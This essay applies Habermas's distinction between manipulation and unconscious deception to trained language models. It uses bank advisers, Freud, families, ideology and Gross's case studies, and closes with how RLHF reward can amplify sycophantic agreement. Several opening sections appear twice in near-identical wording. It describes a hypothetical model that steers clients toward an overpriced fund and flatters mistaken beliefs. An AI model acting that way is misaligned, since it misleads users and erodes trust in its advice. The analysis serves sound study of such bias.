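# Systematically distorted communication and trained language models: can a model deceive without knowing it?

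## How does Habermas separate manipulation from unconscious deception?

The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas uses the term "systematically distorted communication" for exchanges in which at least one party pursues his own end while appearing to converse openly, and hides this from himself as well as from the others. He contrasts it with manipulation, in which the speaker knows what he is doing. Habermas had people in mind, but the distinction also bears on chatbots, whose answers can repeatedly lean the same way although nobody told them to.

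Habermas lived from 18 June 1929 to 14 March 2026. In *Zum Gedenken an Jürgen Habermas*, his biographer Müller-Doohm (2026) quotes him on the problem that moved him, which was how a fragile social life that keeps tearing apart can succeed. As a small child he had operations on a cleft palate, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thought his later trouble with speaking might partly explain his interest in communication. Reference works usually place him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of social critics around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno.

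### Understanding and success

In the 1960s Habermas separated labour, which aims at technical control, from interaction, which aims at mutual understanding. In his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984; German original 1981), he drew a similar distinction within social life, between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding that each of them could question and accept for reasons. In strategic action, someone pursues his own success and treats other people's responses as something to influence. Builders who discuss who should do which job and agree on a plan they all find sensible are acting communicatively, whereas a foreman who gets the same plan carried out by threatening to dock their pay is acting strategically.

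Habermas distinguishes communicative from strategic action by how people's plans fit together, not by whether the people are selfish. He grants that people who come to an understanding still "pursue their particular aims." He did once define communicative action as action in which everyone pursues only the aims that lie in speaking itself, such as getting a warning or a promise across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* finds that too strong and prefers a later formula of his, which allows a speaker to want further things from the conversation so long as he seeks understanding "without reservation" and reaches the rest through it. Several critics add that strategic action need not be selfish either, since a person can steer others for the sake of a charity. "Success" therefore means whatever result the actor is after, including one he thinks good for the person he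 is steering.

Habermas holds that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes three validity claims at once. The speaker claims that what he says is true, that it is right to say under the norms that apply between him and the hearer, and that he is truthful, meaning that he sincerely thinks, feels or intends what he expresses. The hearer can question any of these claims. For example, a skater who is told that the ice is thin can answer that it isn't, that the speaker has no right to order her off the lake, or that he just wants the lake to himself.

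The count of three validity claims is open to dispute. Legewie, in *Interpreting Text and Image*, a lecture course on analysing qualitative data, counts intelligibility as a fourth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Truthfulness is the claim that matters most for deception, and Habermas distinguishes two kinds of untruthful expression when he writes that hearers can reject them "as deceptions or self-deceptions".

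### The scheme of 1981

Habermas drew his scheme of deceptions near the end of the chapter "Social Action, Purposive Activity, and Communication". He was answering the objection that an account built on idealised single utterances is too far from the way people really talk. He replied in part that one needs a clear picture of understanding to describe how it goes wrong, and he used disorders of communication as an example. The scheme is a tree with three forks, which Legewie reproduces in slightly modified form.

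Habermas's classification starts with social action, which excludes purely technical work on things, and divides it into communicative and strategic action. Strategic action can be open or latent. In open strategic action, the other party can see what is going on, as in Legewie's examples of bullying and offers of reward. In latent strategic action, the actor passes for someone who seeks understanding. The German version of the lecture, published by the research software maker ATLAS.ti, uses the term *verdeckt strategisches Handeln*, which English writers translate as "latent" or "concealed" strategic action. Only latent strategic action divides further, into conscious deception (manipulation) and unconscious deception (systematically distorted communication).

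One can rewrite the four end points as answers to three questions.

| | What is the speaker after? | What does the hearer take it for? | What does the speaker take it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative action | understanding | understanding | understanding |
| Open strategic action | success | success | success |
| Manipulation | success | understanding | success |
| Systematically distorted communication | success | understanding | understanding |

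The two kinds of deception match in the first two columns and differ only in the last. They can look exactly alike to the hearer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, latent strategy works because the speaker uses language normally and lets his hearers believe that he wants to reach an understanding with them. A salesman who announced that he would say whatever closed the sale would sell less. Habermas drew a much broader conclusion, that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones in general, and most commentators agree that his argument for it fails. I think his scheme of deceptions survives, since it requires only that hearers can mistake strategic action for communicative action.

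## How does Habermas separate manipulation from unconscious deception?

The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas used the term "systematically distorted communication" for exchanges in which at least one party pursues his own ends behind the appearance of an open conversation, and hides this from himself as well as from the others. In manipulation, by contrast, the speaker knows what he is doing. Habermas had people in mind, but the distinction also bears on chatbots, whose answers can be consistently slanted without anyone having instructed them to be.

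Habermas lived from 18 June 1929 to 14 March 2026. In *Zum Gedenken an Jürgen Habermas*, his biographer Müller-Doohm (2026) quotes him on the problem that moved him, which was how a fragile social life that keeps tearing apart can succeed. As a child he had operations on a cleft palate, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thought his later trouble speaking might partly explain his interest in communication. Reference works usually place him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of social critics around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno.

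### Understanding and success

In the 1960s Habermas separated labour, which aims at technical control, from interaction, which aims at mutual understanding. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (Habermas, 1984; German original 1981) draws a similar distinction between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding that each of them could question and accept for reasons. In strategic action, someone pursues his own success and treats other people's responses as something to influence. Builders act communicatively when they discuss who should do which job and settle on a plan that all of them find sensible. A foreman who imposes the same plan by threatening to dock their pay acts strategically.

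Communicative and strategic action differ in how people's plans are coordinated, not in how selfish the people are. Habermas grants that people who come to an understanding still "pursue their particular aims." He did once define communicative action more narrowly, as action in which everyone pursues only the aims that lie in speaking itself, such as getting a warning or a promise across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* finds that too strong and prefers his later formula, which lets a speaker have further aims so long as he seeks understanding "without reservation" and achieves those aims through it. Several critics add that strategic action need not be selfish, since a person can steer others for the sake of a charity. "Success" therefore means whatever result the actor wants, including one that he thinks is good for the person he is steering.

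According to Habermas, anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes three validity claims at once: that what he says is true, that he is right to say it under the norms that apply between him and the hearer, and that he is truthful, meaning that he sincerely thinks, feels or intends what he expresses. The hearer may question each claim. A skater warned that the ice is thin can answer that it is not, that the speaker has no business ordering her off the lake, or that he just wants the lake to himself.

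The number of validity claims, three, is open to dispute. Legewie, in *Interpreting Text and Image*, a lecture course on analysing qualitative data, counts intelligibility as a fourth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports the objection that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Truthfulness is the claim that matters most for deception, and Habermas already distinguishes the two kinds of deception when he writes that hearers can reject untruthful expressions "as deceptions or self-deceptions".

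### The scheme of 1981

Habermas drew his scheme of deceptions near the end of the chapter "Social Action, Purposive Activity, and Communication". He was answering the objection that an account built on idealised single utterances is hopelessly far from how people really talk. Part of his reply was that one needs a clear picture of understanding to describe how it goes wrong, and he used disorders of communication as an example. Legewie reproduces the figure, a tree with three forks, in a modified form.

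Habermas's classification starts with social action, which excludes purely technical work on things. Social action is either communicative or strategic, and strategic action is either open or latent. In open strategic action, the other party can see what is going on. Legewie's examples are bullying and offers of reward. In latent strategic action, the actor appears to seek understanding. The term in the German version of the lecture, published by the research software maker ATLAS.ti, is *verdeckt strategisches Handeln*, which English writers translate as "latent" or "concealed" strategic action. Only latent strategic action divides further, into conscious deception, or manipulation, and unconscious deception, or systematically distorted communication.

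One can rewrite the four end points as answers to three questions.

| | What is the speaker after? | What does the hearer take it for? | What does the speaker take it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative action | understanding | understanding | understanding |
| Open strategic action | success | success | success |
| Manipulation | success | understanding | success |
| Systematically distorted communication | success | understanding | understanding |

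The two kinds of deception differ only in the last column, and they can look identical to the hearer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a latently strategic speaker uses language normally and lets his hearers believe that he wants an understanding with them, and the effect he is after depends on that belief. A salesman who announced that he would say whatever closed the sale would sell less. Habermas drew the broader conclusion that strategic uses of language in general are parasitic on communicative ones, and most commentators agree that his argument for it fails. But his scheme of deceptions requires only that hearers can mistake strategic action for communicative action.

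Plenty of indirect or misleading speech falls outside the scheme. Jokes, irony and fiction mix up appearance and reality on purpose, and Habermas treats this as an ability that children learn as they grow up. When two people start far apart, one may also have to use hints to bring the other round to a thought that he cannot yet state openly. Habermas admits that this is a strategic element, but he counts it as communicative action as long as the whole stretch of talk stands, for everyone involved, under the presuppositions of mutual understanding. The exchange therefore has to be judged as a whole, since a single slanted sentence proves little.

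### The conditions for unconscious deception

For the unconscious kind, Habermas's passage yields four conditions:

1. A party acts for success.
2. He keeps up the appearance of seeking an understanding.
3. He deceives himself about the fact that he is doing this.
4. The disturbance lies within him and between him and others at the same time.

Manipulation shares the first two. In place of the others it has a speaker who knows what he is after and leaves his hearers to believe that all the conditions of communicative action hold. (In the prose Habermas moves so quickly from latent strategic action to manipulation that the terms seem to coincide; the figure, where unconscious deception hangs from the same branch, corrects the impression.)

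The third condition requires the speaker to deceive himself about his own attitude, specifically the fact that he is trying to get a result. Being wrong about other things does not meet it. The scope of the fourth condition is less clear. Habermas introduces it through psychoanalysis, as what happens when people deal with conflicts unconsciously through defence mechanisms, and he does not say whether a case without inner conflict would qualify.

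Habermas (1982) restated the distinction in *A reply to my critics*, a year after the German edition. Gross (2010) quotes both definitions in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, which reconstructs the concept from Habermas's scattered remarks. In manipulation, at least one participant deceives the others about "the non-fulfillment of the conditions of communicative action", conditions that he has apparently accepted. In systematically distorted communication, at least one participant deceives himself about the fact that he "is actually behaving strategically". The two definitions now have the same structure and differ in who is deceived. The manipulator of 1982 deceives others, whereas the manipulator of 1981 leaves them in a false belief, which he could do by keeping quiet. More important, the definition of systematically distorted communication that Gross quotes does not mention defence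 mechanisms or a disturbance within the speaker, so the first three conditions are enough to meet it.

Which version one adopts matters for any speaker without a human-like psyche, and Habermas left little basis for choosing. Gross observes that he virtually ignored systematically distorted communication later in his career. Biskamp (2019), in *Ideologiekritik als Kritik systematisch verzerrter Kommunikationsbedingungen*, likewise calls the concept marginal and underdeveloped in Habermas's theory of society, and notes that his fullest treatment of it deals mainly with talk inside families.

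### Two advisers

Suppose Ruth and Paul work at the same bank, which pays its staff a bonus for every sale of its own fund. Each tells a client, in the same words, that this fund suits her best, though it charges more than a comparable one elsewhere. Ruth knows the other fund would serve the client better, but Paul doesn't, and he would describe his work as helping people. He once had doubts, but they were unpleasant, and now he finds a respectable reason to pass over the cheaper fund whenever it comes up.

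Both advisers present a sale they want as advice, and their clients lose the same amount of money. Ruth manipulates her client. Paul's case is systematically distorted communication, at least on the leaner version of the concept, and his old doubts provide some of the inner conflict that the stricter version requires. The difference shows when a client uses her right to question the truthfulness claim and asks whether the advice would be the same without the bonus. Both advisers say yes, but Ruth is lying and Paul believes his answer. Paul's sincerity makes things worse for the client, because asking him is the most natural way to check his advice, and it gets her an honest but false assurance.

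Unlike Paul, an adviser may give slanted advice unknowingly because of a factual error. His colleague Ines recommends the same fund because she is reading last year's table of charges. She wants to reach an understanding with her client but has a fact wrong, so her advice is communicative action with a truth claim that fails. She would change her recommendation if she saw the current table. Paul would find another argument for the bank's fund, though such arguments might stop occurring to him some time after the bonus was removed. Biskamp draws a similar distinction for the beliefs of whole societies: false ideas unconnected with relations of power count as errors or misunderstandings, even when many people share them.

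Paul has real counterparts in one of Gross's main cases, American physicians who do not acknowledge that drug companies' promotions influence their prescriptions. The case fits Habermas's conditions a little awkwardly, because the success at stake is largely the companies'. Gross deals with this by describing self-deceived speakers as people who believe they control the exchange but have given up that control to family members, governments or special interests, depending on the setting. The physicians still have aims, but the companies have helped shape them.

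Actual advisers will rarely be pure cases of either kind. Legewie tells his students that these are ideal types which everyday talk blends, and he quotes Habermas on a grey area that includes both "intended and involuntary insincerity". The sociologist David Strecker, as Biskamp reports his version, considers communication systematically distorted whenever conscious deceit or unconscious distortion shields certain validity claims from effective questioning. That concept is useful for studying a whole society, where the sources of distortion mostly mix, but it gives up the distinction between Ruth and Paul.

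### A speaker without an evident aim

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating from the words so far what is likely to come next. Its developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts an enormous number of values inside the program, first to fit large quantities of existing text and then, usually, to produce answers that score well with human or automated judges. Training gives the model both the ability to answer and habits of answering, some of which no developer asked for.

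Such a model could take the place of the two advisers and, in friendly and reasonable words, recommend the bank's fund to thousands of clients more often than the fund deserves. If no one at the bank told it to do this, and nothing in the conversations looks like a plan to mislead, does Habermas's scheme count it as manipulation or as unconscious deception?

The model seems to have nothing like Ruth's knowledge, but that is not enough to class it with Paul, the adviser who deceives without knowing it. Habermas separates manipulation from unconscious deception only within latent strategic action, so a case must first meet the conditions of his earlier distinctions. Manipulation and unconscious deception both require someone who acts towards another person to get a result. Ruth and Paul both want the sale, though Paul is not honest with himself about wanting it. If the model has no aim, it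 falls outside the scheme, and the question of what it knows does not arise. It also cannot be classed with Ines, because she aims to reach an understanding with her client.

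## How can a speaker deceive others without knowing it?

Paul, the bank adviser who pushes his employer's fund and sincerely thinks he is helping, illustrates an old difficulty about self-deception. If he knows that the other fund is better, he is lying, but if he has no idea, he seems to have made a mistake without deceiving anyone. To be self-deceived, he must have a motive that he is unaware of and that shapes what he says. Habermas took his account of how this can happen from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and applied it to individuals, families and whole societies.

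### A motive that loses its words

According to Micaloni's *Bisogni repressi e deformazione del testo pubblico*, Habermas turned to psychoanalysis at the end of the 1960s for methods and diagnoses that a critical theory of society could use. Freud considered his theory strict empirical science, but Habermas argued in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) that Freud had found a form of guided self-reflection. Habermas therefore described repression, the process by which a person pushes a wish out of consciousness, as something that happens to the person's language.

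Gross quotes the central passage of the book, which an invented case can illustrate. Suppose that Clara grew up with a father who flew into a rage whenever she wanted something he didn't. She could neither win against him nor leave, so she stopped admitting such wishes, even to herself. Habermas calls this a "flight from a superior partner". Her defence removes from shared speech the words that would have named her motive, such as "I'm angry because it's my turn". She keeps her grammar and vocabulary, and nobody would notice anything odd about the way she talks, but some of her words have acquired a private meaning. Whenever her husband decides something without consulting her, she tells him she is "tired" and goes upstairs, and by now the word means anger as well as lack of sleep.

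Habermas calls such an expression a symptom, a substitute for words that have dropped out of shared use. It keeps a hidden connection with ordinary language and works because people confuse the two, taking "tired" as a remark about sleep. Someone who knew Clara's childhood could work out the rule that ties the word to her anger. But the rule comes from chance events in her own life, and no community of speakers shares it, so neither she nor her husband can interpret the symptom. She misleads him, but if he asked whether anything was wrong, she would sincerely say no.

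Two years later Habermas (1970), in *On systematically distorted communication*, examined the same process from the analyst's side, asking how anyone comes to understand utterances that at first make no sense. Oka (1983), in *A Critical Inquiry into the Grounding of the Concept of Distorted Communication*, quotes the essay at length. Habermas lists signs of distortion at several levels. In language, the speaker departs from the accepted rules, for example by packing several meanings into one word or using a word for its opposite. In behaviour, the speaker is rigid and compulsively repetitive. Across the whole exchange, the speaker's words, actions and gestures no longer agree, as when Clara says in a level voice that she is tired and then slams the bedroom door. Behind the symptoms at each level, Habermas finds a content that the speaker has "excommunicated" from public language and that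 is "inaccessible even to the author to whom it must, nevertheless, be ascribed". Both conditions are necessary, because Clara would be lying if she had access to the meaning, and there would be no deceiver if the meaning were not hers.

Habermas also conjectures about where the lost content goes. He supposes that before children master grammatical speech, they use more primitive symbols, which he calls palaeosymbols. These do not yet separate a sign from its meaning or from the thing it stands for, and private associations outweigh shared ones. When a speaker represses something, its representation returns to that level, and a symptom fills the gap. In projection and denial, material from the primitive level instead breaks into the person's speech uncontrolled.

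The analyst works out what a symptom means by comparing scenes, a method Habermas takes from Alfred Lorenzer. The patient acts out a puzzling scene in everyday life and repeats it with the analyst, who takes the place of someone the patient once feared. The analyst uses these two scenes to reconstruct the childhood scene behind them, and the patient has to confirm the reconstruction by reflecting on it. Habermas argues that one cannot say what the symptom means without explaining how it arose, and that the explanation needs a theory of how childhood relationships shape a personality. An analyst with a wrong theory may therefore misread Clara's "tired". Ordinary interpretation carries less of this risk because any competent speaker can check it.

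### False agreement in families

So far Clara's husband is only the person she misleads. Habermas's 1974 essay "Reflections on Communicative Pathology" gives the other people in a conversation a larger part. Barbara Fultner summarizes its argument in the introduction to her translation, Habermas (2001), *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction*. Normally, when a hearer rejects a claim, the speaker gives reasons for it or shows by his conduct that he meant it. Communication becomes systematically distorted when people keep violating or suspending their claims to be intelligible, truthful, right or sincere, and never discuss the violation.

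Families are especially prone to this. People form their identities there and look to their relatives to confirm them, and everyone expects the family to act as a unit even though each member has his own wants. Some of the resulting conflicts are too strong to suppress completely but cannot be brought into the open, because they threaten someone's sense of who he is. The members then protect their agreement by interrupting, breaking off the conversation, restating a disagreement as an agreement or showing a feeling in return that they do not have. In the extreme case they behave so inconsistently that nobody can make sense of them. Habermas calls the result a pseudo-consensus. He finds it paradoxical because people keep up the appearance of agreement through the same validity claims that they are violating. For example, when Clara's husband asks whether she minds, she assures him that she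 doesn't, and he is relieved and drops the subject. Her assurance is insincere, but it keeps up the appearance of agreement because they both treat it as sincere.

Gross describes a more turbulent version from the same essay. An upset family member is received calmly, takes the calm for indifference and becomes angry, and the others respond with anger. Habermas draws here on R. D. Laing, who had the impression that people defend their sense of being one continuous person more fiercely when more of it is fantasy.

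The 1974 essay therefore treats concealment as something several people do together, whereas *Knowledge and Human Interests* describes a single speaker who expresses a meaning she cannot understand. In the family, each person's way of avoiding the subject makes it easier for the others to avoid it. A member's unawareness depends partly on the rest of the family, who would steer her away from the conflict if she began to see it.

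Habermas connects this with power. The more potential for conflict a family has, the less able it is to solve its problems, and that potential depends on how the family distributes power. He allows that a distribution can be "healthy" even if some members get more of what they want than others. His standard for what is healthy is an idealised model of undisturbed communication, not the average family or the customs of any one culture. Susen (2009), in *Between Emancipation and Domination*, accordingly treats distorted communication as the counterpart of Habermas's "ideal speech situation", a discussion in which only the better argument has any force. Real conversations seldom come near that, as Habermas knew, so falling short of it cannot by itself count as distortion. In the 1974 account, distortion involves people repeatedly violating the presuppositions of communication without being able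 to discuss the violation.

Fultner's reading is hard to reconcile with Habermas's 1981 scheme, which classes unconscious deception as strategic action. She explains that distortion does not come from a retreat into strategic action, since communicative action continues despite the violation. On her account, it is enough that Clara breaks the claim to sincerity without noticing. Under the 1981 scheme, Clara must also be after some result, such as getting out of a quarrel. Fultner's examples of unwitting violation include a competent speaker who expresses herself unintelligibly and a person who breaks a social norm while believing she is following it, and neither needs to be pursuing a result. The earlier concept is wider and might cover a speaker without an evident aim, but Habermas used the narrower one when he placed distortion alongside manipulation.

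### From neurosis to ideology

Habermas had extended his account from individuals to whole societies in *Knowledge and Human Interests*, where he wrote that whatever drives an individual to neurosis also moves society to establish institutions. Gross considers this an early misstep because it makes every institution look like an illness. Drawing on Habermas's later work, he instead treats an institution as pathological only to the extent that it responds as rigidly as a neurotic does. His example is an economy that keeps producing goods whether or not anyone wants or can afford them.

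The analogy is still incomplete, because a society had no childhood in which to flee from a parent and has no single mind from which to banish a motive. In an essay on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Habermas describes a mechanism that requires neither. He writes that structural violence, a form of force that nobody notices as force, blocks the exchanges in which people form and spread the convictions that make a political order legitimate. As a result, people acquire convictions by which they deceive themselves about themselves and their situation. He uses the word ideology for "illusions that are afforded the power of common convictions". Gross adds that ideologies justify inequalities of power, and that those who gain from the inequalities help to keep the ideologies in place.

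Ideology and neurosis are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. Clara once had a wish and lost the words for it, whereas a person who grows up inside an ideology may never have had the forbidden thought, because nobody was in a position to suggest it. Unequal power plays a part in both cases, and in both the person gives sincere but unreliable answers when asked. The theory of repression applies much less well to ideology, which affects how much of the account depends on Freud.

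### Three cases

Gross tests the concept on actual speech by comparing three cases, a method he takes from the political scientist Alexander George. George recommended such comparisons for building and refining theories but warned that a few cases cannot show how common something is. Gross picked cases that differ in scope: one spans a whole society, one involves a single aspect of many societies, and one is limited to a single profession.

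His material on Nazi language comes from Victor Klemperer, a rabbi's son and convert to Lutheranism who survived in Dresden because his wife counted as "Aryan". While on the run after the city was bombed, Klemperer befriended a Lithuanian pharmacist. She opposed the war and resented Hitler's contempt for other nations, including her grandmother's. When Klemperer suggested that the same argument might apply to Jews, she thought they were a different case. She said she had always avoided them because one heard and read so much about them. Later that night, after an air raid, she burst out that it was "a Jewish war after all". Klemperer heard the same idioms everywhere he went, even from Jews. He believed that people absorbed such phrases mechanically, and that someone who said "fanatical" for "heroic" long enough would come to believe that fanatics were heroes.

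The pharmacist shows how a decent person can repeat a lie in good faith, but she fits Habermas's 1982 definition less well than Gross assumes. The definition requires a speaker to be wrong about her own purposes. The pharmacist is wrong about Jews, but it isn't clear that she is wrong about her purposes, since she wants nothing from Klemperer. Gross can answer that she has ceded control to the regime, so the purpose is the regime's. But the definition doesn't mention such a transfer, and accepting one widens the concept.

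The second case is sexist language, which has no author. A young airline passenger asks his wife, "How about some more coffee, hon?", and then asks a middle-aged flight attendant the same question. He may think the request is perfectly proper, but she will rightly hear it as belittling. Gross collects wider patterns from research on language and gender. French speakers use a masculine plural for a man and a woman together, and men take longer turns in conversation and interrupt more often. Some of his generalisations go too far. He says that feminine nouns invariably derive from masculine ones, but English forms "widower" from "widow". He also traces the whole pattern to the division of labour among hunter-gatherers without citing evidence.

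He suggests that people kept using such language to maintain male dominance after the conditions that produced it had gone, mostly without being aware of it, and that some later came to use it knowingly. The same sentence would then change from unconscious deception to manipulation once the speaker became aware of what it was doing. Gross thinks opponents of language reform are defending the deliberate use of such language to maintain dominance, "despite their disclaimers". He can't know this on his own theory, because a self-deceived opponent would make the same disclaimers.

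The best evidence comes from American doctors, whose beliefs about their prescribing can be compared with what they prescribe. Gross first cites a review of research on drug promotion, including a study in which doctors who had dealings with a company were between 9 and 21 times more likely than others to have asked their hospital to stock that company's drug. Companies may seek out doctors who already favour their products, so the association does not measure how far promotion changed doctors' minds. Gross notes that such studies concern only manipulation and strategic action. He argues that self-deception requires that promotion persuade the doctors while they remain convinced that it has not.

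Gross relies here on a survey of residents, doctors still in training, by Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee. He reports that 84% of them thought industry gifts influenced other physicians, while 82% thought the gifts did not influence them. I have not checked these percentages against the survey, and Gross's paper is careless with references, listing Klemperer's book under Habermas's name. If the figures are roughly right, many residents misjudged the influence of gifts, but their answers don't show whether they underestimated it on themselves or overestimated it on their colleagues.

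Gross reports more direct evidence from a study by Orlowski and Wateska (1992). Doctors prescribed more of a drug company's drugs after the company paid all their expenses to attend symposia in the American sun belt. Most were unaware of the change and denied that such enticements affected them. The prescriptions contradict the doctors' own account, which is evidence that the pharmacist's outburst cannot provide.

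Gross takes his explanation from Dana and Loewenstein (2003), who used social science to study gifts to physicians. They concluded that people with a stake in a decision are biased even when they try to be impartial. People also deny the bias, and succumb to it even after being taught about it. Self-interest acts indirectly, by changing which information people look for and how heavily they weigh it. A doctor can therefore reason honestly at every step and still reach the conclusion that the company giving the gifts wants.

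### Planners, by-products and institutions

Klemperer writes that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Alfred Rosenberg, the party's philosopher, deliberately created Nazi language by taking ways of speaking that had belonged to individuals or tiny groups and making them common property. They invented few words, and mainly changed how often people used existing words and what value people attached to them. If that is right, the two men knew what they were doing, but people like the pharmacist did not. Deliberate manipulation can therefore produce self-deceived speakers who then sincerely mislead others.

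According to Gross, nobody planned sexist language, and it outlasted the conditions that produced it. The drug companies fall between this case and that of the Nazis, who intended harm. The companies set out to persuade doctors, but Gross regards the harm to patients as incidental to fierce competition. Whether a distortion was intended at the start doesn't settle whether its eventual speakers deceive themselves, so one has to look at the speakers to find out.

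In all these cases, Gross concludes, persuasion needs institutions to support it. His example is a man with tennis elbow who saw the physician John Abramson. Abramson suggested restringing the racket, a forearm band and cold compresses, but the man wanted Celebrex because his friends were getting good relief from it. Abramson explained that it would work no better than other anti-inflammatory drugs and cost much more. The patient replied that his insurance would pay, and made it clear that he would find another doctor if Abramson refused. Gross thinks this conversation was likely because the country permits advertising of prescription drugs to the public, insurance hides the price, and short appointments leave doctors no time to argue and patients little reason to trust them. These conditions would remain if one company or one weak-willed doctor were removed.

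The institutions differ from case to case. The Nazi state enforced its language, while the institutions that sustain sexist language arose for other purposes. Gross's general conclusion is plausible, but George's method does not allow Gross to extend it beyond the cases he chose. The conclusion would also fit families, if one counts the family as an institution.

Institutions can also impose a vocabulary without distorting communication. Surgeons in training must master technical terms before the profession admits them, and most learn the terms without asking why. Gross does not count this as distortion, because there is a rationale and a novice who asks for it will get it. By contrast, a patient who asks his doctor about the free trip gets an answer as unreliable as Paul's.

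### The account without repression

The sociologist Nick Crossley argued in 2004 that Habermas never properly established the concept of systematically distorted communication, which remains "overly dependent upon a psychological frame of reference". His reason, quoted on Powerbase's wiki page *On systematically distorted communication*, is that Habermas said he wanted to adopt the form of psychoanalytic criticism without its content, but his 1970 essay kept the content and described distorted communication as a mental illness. Crossley thinks this leaves a theoretical gap, which he tries to fill with Pierre Bourdieu's sociology.

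The objection holds for Habermas's 1970 account, which relies on palaeosymbols and reconstructed childhood scenes and so gives little help with a prescribing habit or a political slogan. It applies less well to his accounts of the manoeuvres families use to protect a false agreement and of the blocked discussions in the essay on Arendt, though he never joined these into one theory. Some readers want more psychology from him. *The Isolation of the Unconscious in Habermas's Thought* argues that he limited the role of the unconscious without good reason, and proposes to find both conscious and unconscious structure in speech acts generally.

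Others hold that Habermas dropped the problem. Keane (1984), in *Elements of a Radical Theory of Public Life*, observes that as the theory developed, Habermas increasingly set deformed communication aside and analysed actual speakers as if they already had the competence his ideal presupposes. Ipperciel (1998), in *L'idée de pathologie de la société chez Habermas*, grants that Habermas explicitly rejected psychoanalysis as the model for a critical theory of society, but argues that it kept shaping the later theory through the idea that a society can be ill. Both can be right, since a pattern of thought can persist after its author stops working on the case that suggested it. Neither shows that the concept of systematically distorted communication is mistaken, but Habermas's neglect of it left its weaknesses unrepaired.

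If Freud was wrong, and people do not push wishes into an unconscious from which they return as symptoms, Habermas would lose his explanation of how "tired" came to mean anger, and the analyst would lose the authority to tell Clara what she really means. Habermas would also lose the inner disturbance that his 1981 definition requires. His simpler 1982 definition does not require it and could still hold.

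Without the concept of repression, the explanation of the doctors' case would stay almost the same, because Dana and Loewenstein attribute it to selective attention to information. The explanation of ideology would also hold, insofar as people hold a false conviction because nobody could challenge it. The family is harder to judge. An observer could still see its members interrupt one another and rename their disagreements, but it would be difficult to tell which of them are deceiving themselves and which are knowingly keeping the peace.

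The largest loss in giving up the idea of repression is a clear way to tell self-deception from error. Someone who repressed the truth once knew it, whereas someone who was mistaken never did. The findings on gifts suggest testing instead whether a mistake favours the speaker and persists after correction. Ines, the adviser with the outdated table of charges, would need only a correction. The biased doctor's mistake favours his own interest and persists even after he is taught about the bias. By this test, an observer can recognise a self-serving distortion by changing the information or the incentive and watching what the speaker does, without reading any hidden meaning into his words.

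The replacement is weaker in one respect. Habermas wanted to attribute the hidden content to the speaker, so that the deceiver and the deceived were the same person. A doctor whose interest has biased his search for evidence may never have thought, even unconsciously, that the trip influenced what he prescribed. He gives a sincere but false account of why he made his choices, and whether this counts as self-deception depends on whether self-deception requires that he once knew the truth.

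## How does a trained model come to steer users without being told?

The doctors who prescribed more of a company's drugs after a free trip had an interest that could explain the change. A language model receives no such gifts, and if nobody at the bank told it to favour the bank's own fund, its slant most likely comes from its training. Training can leave a model with a learned bias, a consistent tendency in its output that nobody specified. The bias steers users when it shifts their beliefs or actions in a consistent direction.

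### Learning from text

Developers begin with pretraining, which fits the model to existing text. Each time the model predicts the next piece of text, the training procedure makes the piece that followed a little more likely next time. Over an enormous quantity of text, the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in that text.

Suppose that seven in ten web articles comparing the bank's fund with a cheaper one favour the bank's, because the bank paid for most of them. A model that fits those articles well will complete a new comparison in the bank's favour about seven times in ten. The bank's marketing staff wanted readers to buy the fund, but they weren't thinking of chatbots, and the model's developers may never have looked at the articles. Klemperer thought that people absorbed Nazi idioms in much the same way, mechanically and because they met them so often.

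### Learning from ratings

Pretraining produces a program that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the program on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The program writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

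One common reward signal comes from people's comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers with the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons. The formula can also be used to infer scores from raters' choices, since the gap r_A − r_B equals the logarithm of the odds that raters pick A over B.

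Developers then tune the language model for higher reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Let β be the weight of that penalty. If the tuning procedure finds the best possible trade-off, the result has a simple form:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same formula but write β for the reciprocal, so a large β in their paper means strong pressure. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They point out that real tuning only approximates the formula. With β as used here, the formula implies that for any two answers A and B, the odds of A against B after tuning are the original odds times exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

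Suppose a client wrongly thinks the bank's fund is the best one for her, says so, and asks for an opinion. The untuned model agrees with her half the time and corrects her half the time. When an agreeing and a correcting answer are of equal quality, raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an exponent of about 2, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4 and raises the probability from 50% to about 88%. The value of β is only an illustration, and the outcome depends heavily on it.

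| β | Odds of agreeing rise by a factor of | Share of agreeing answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

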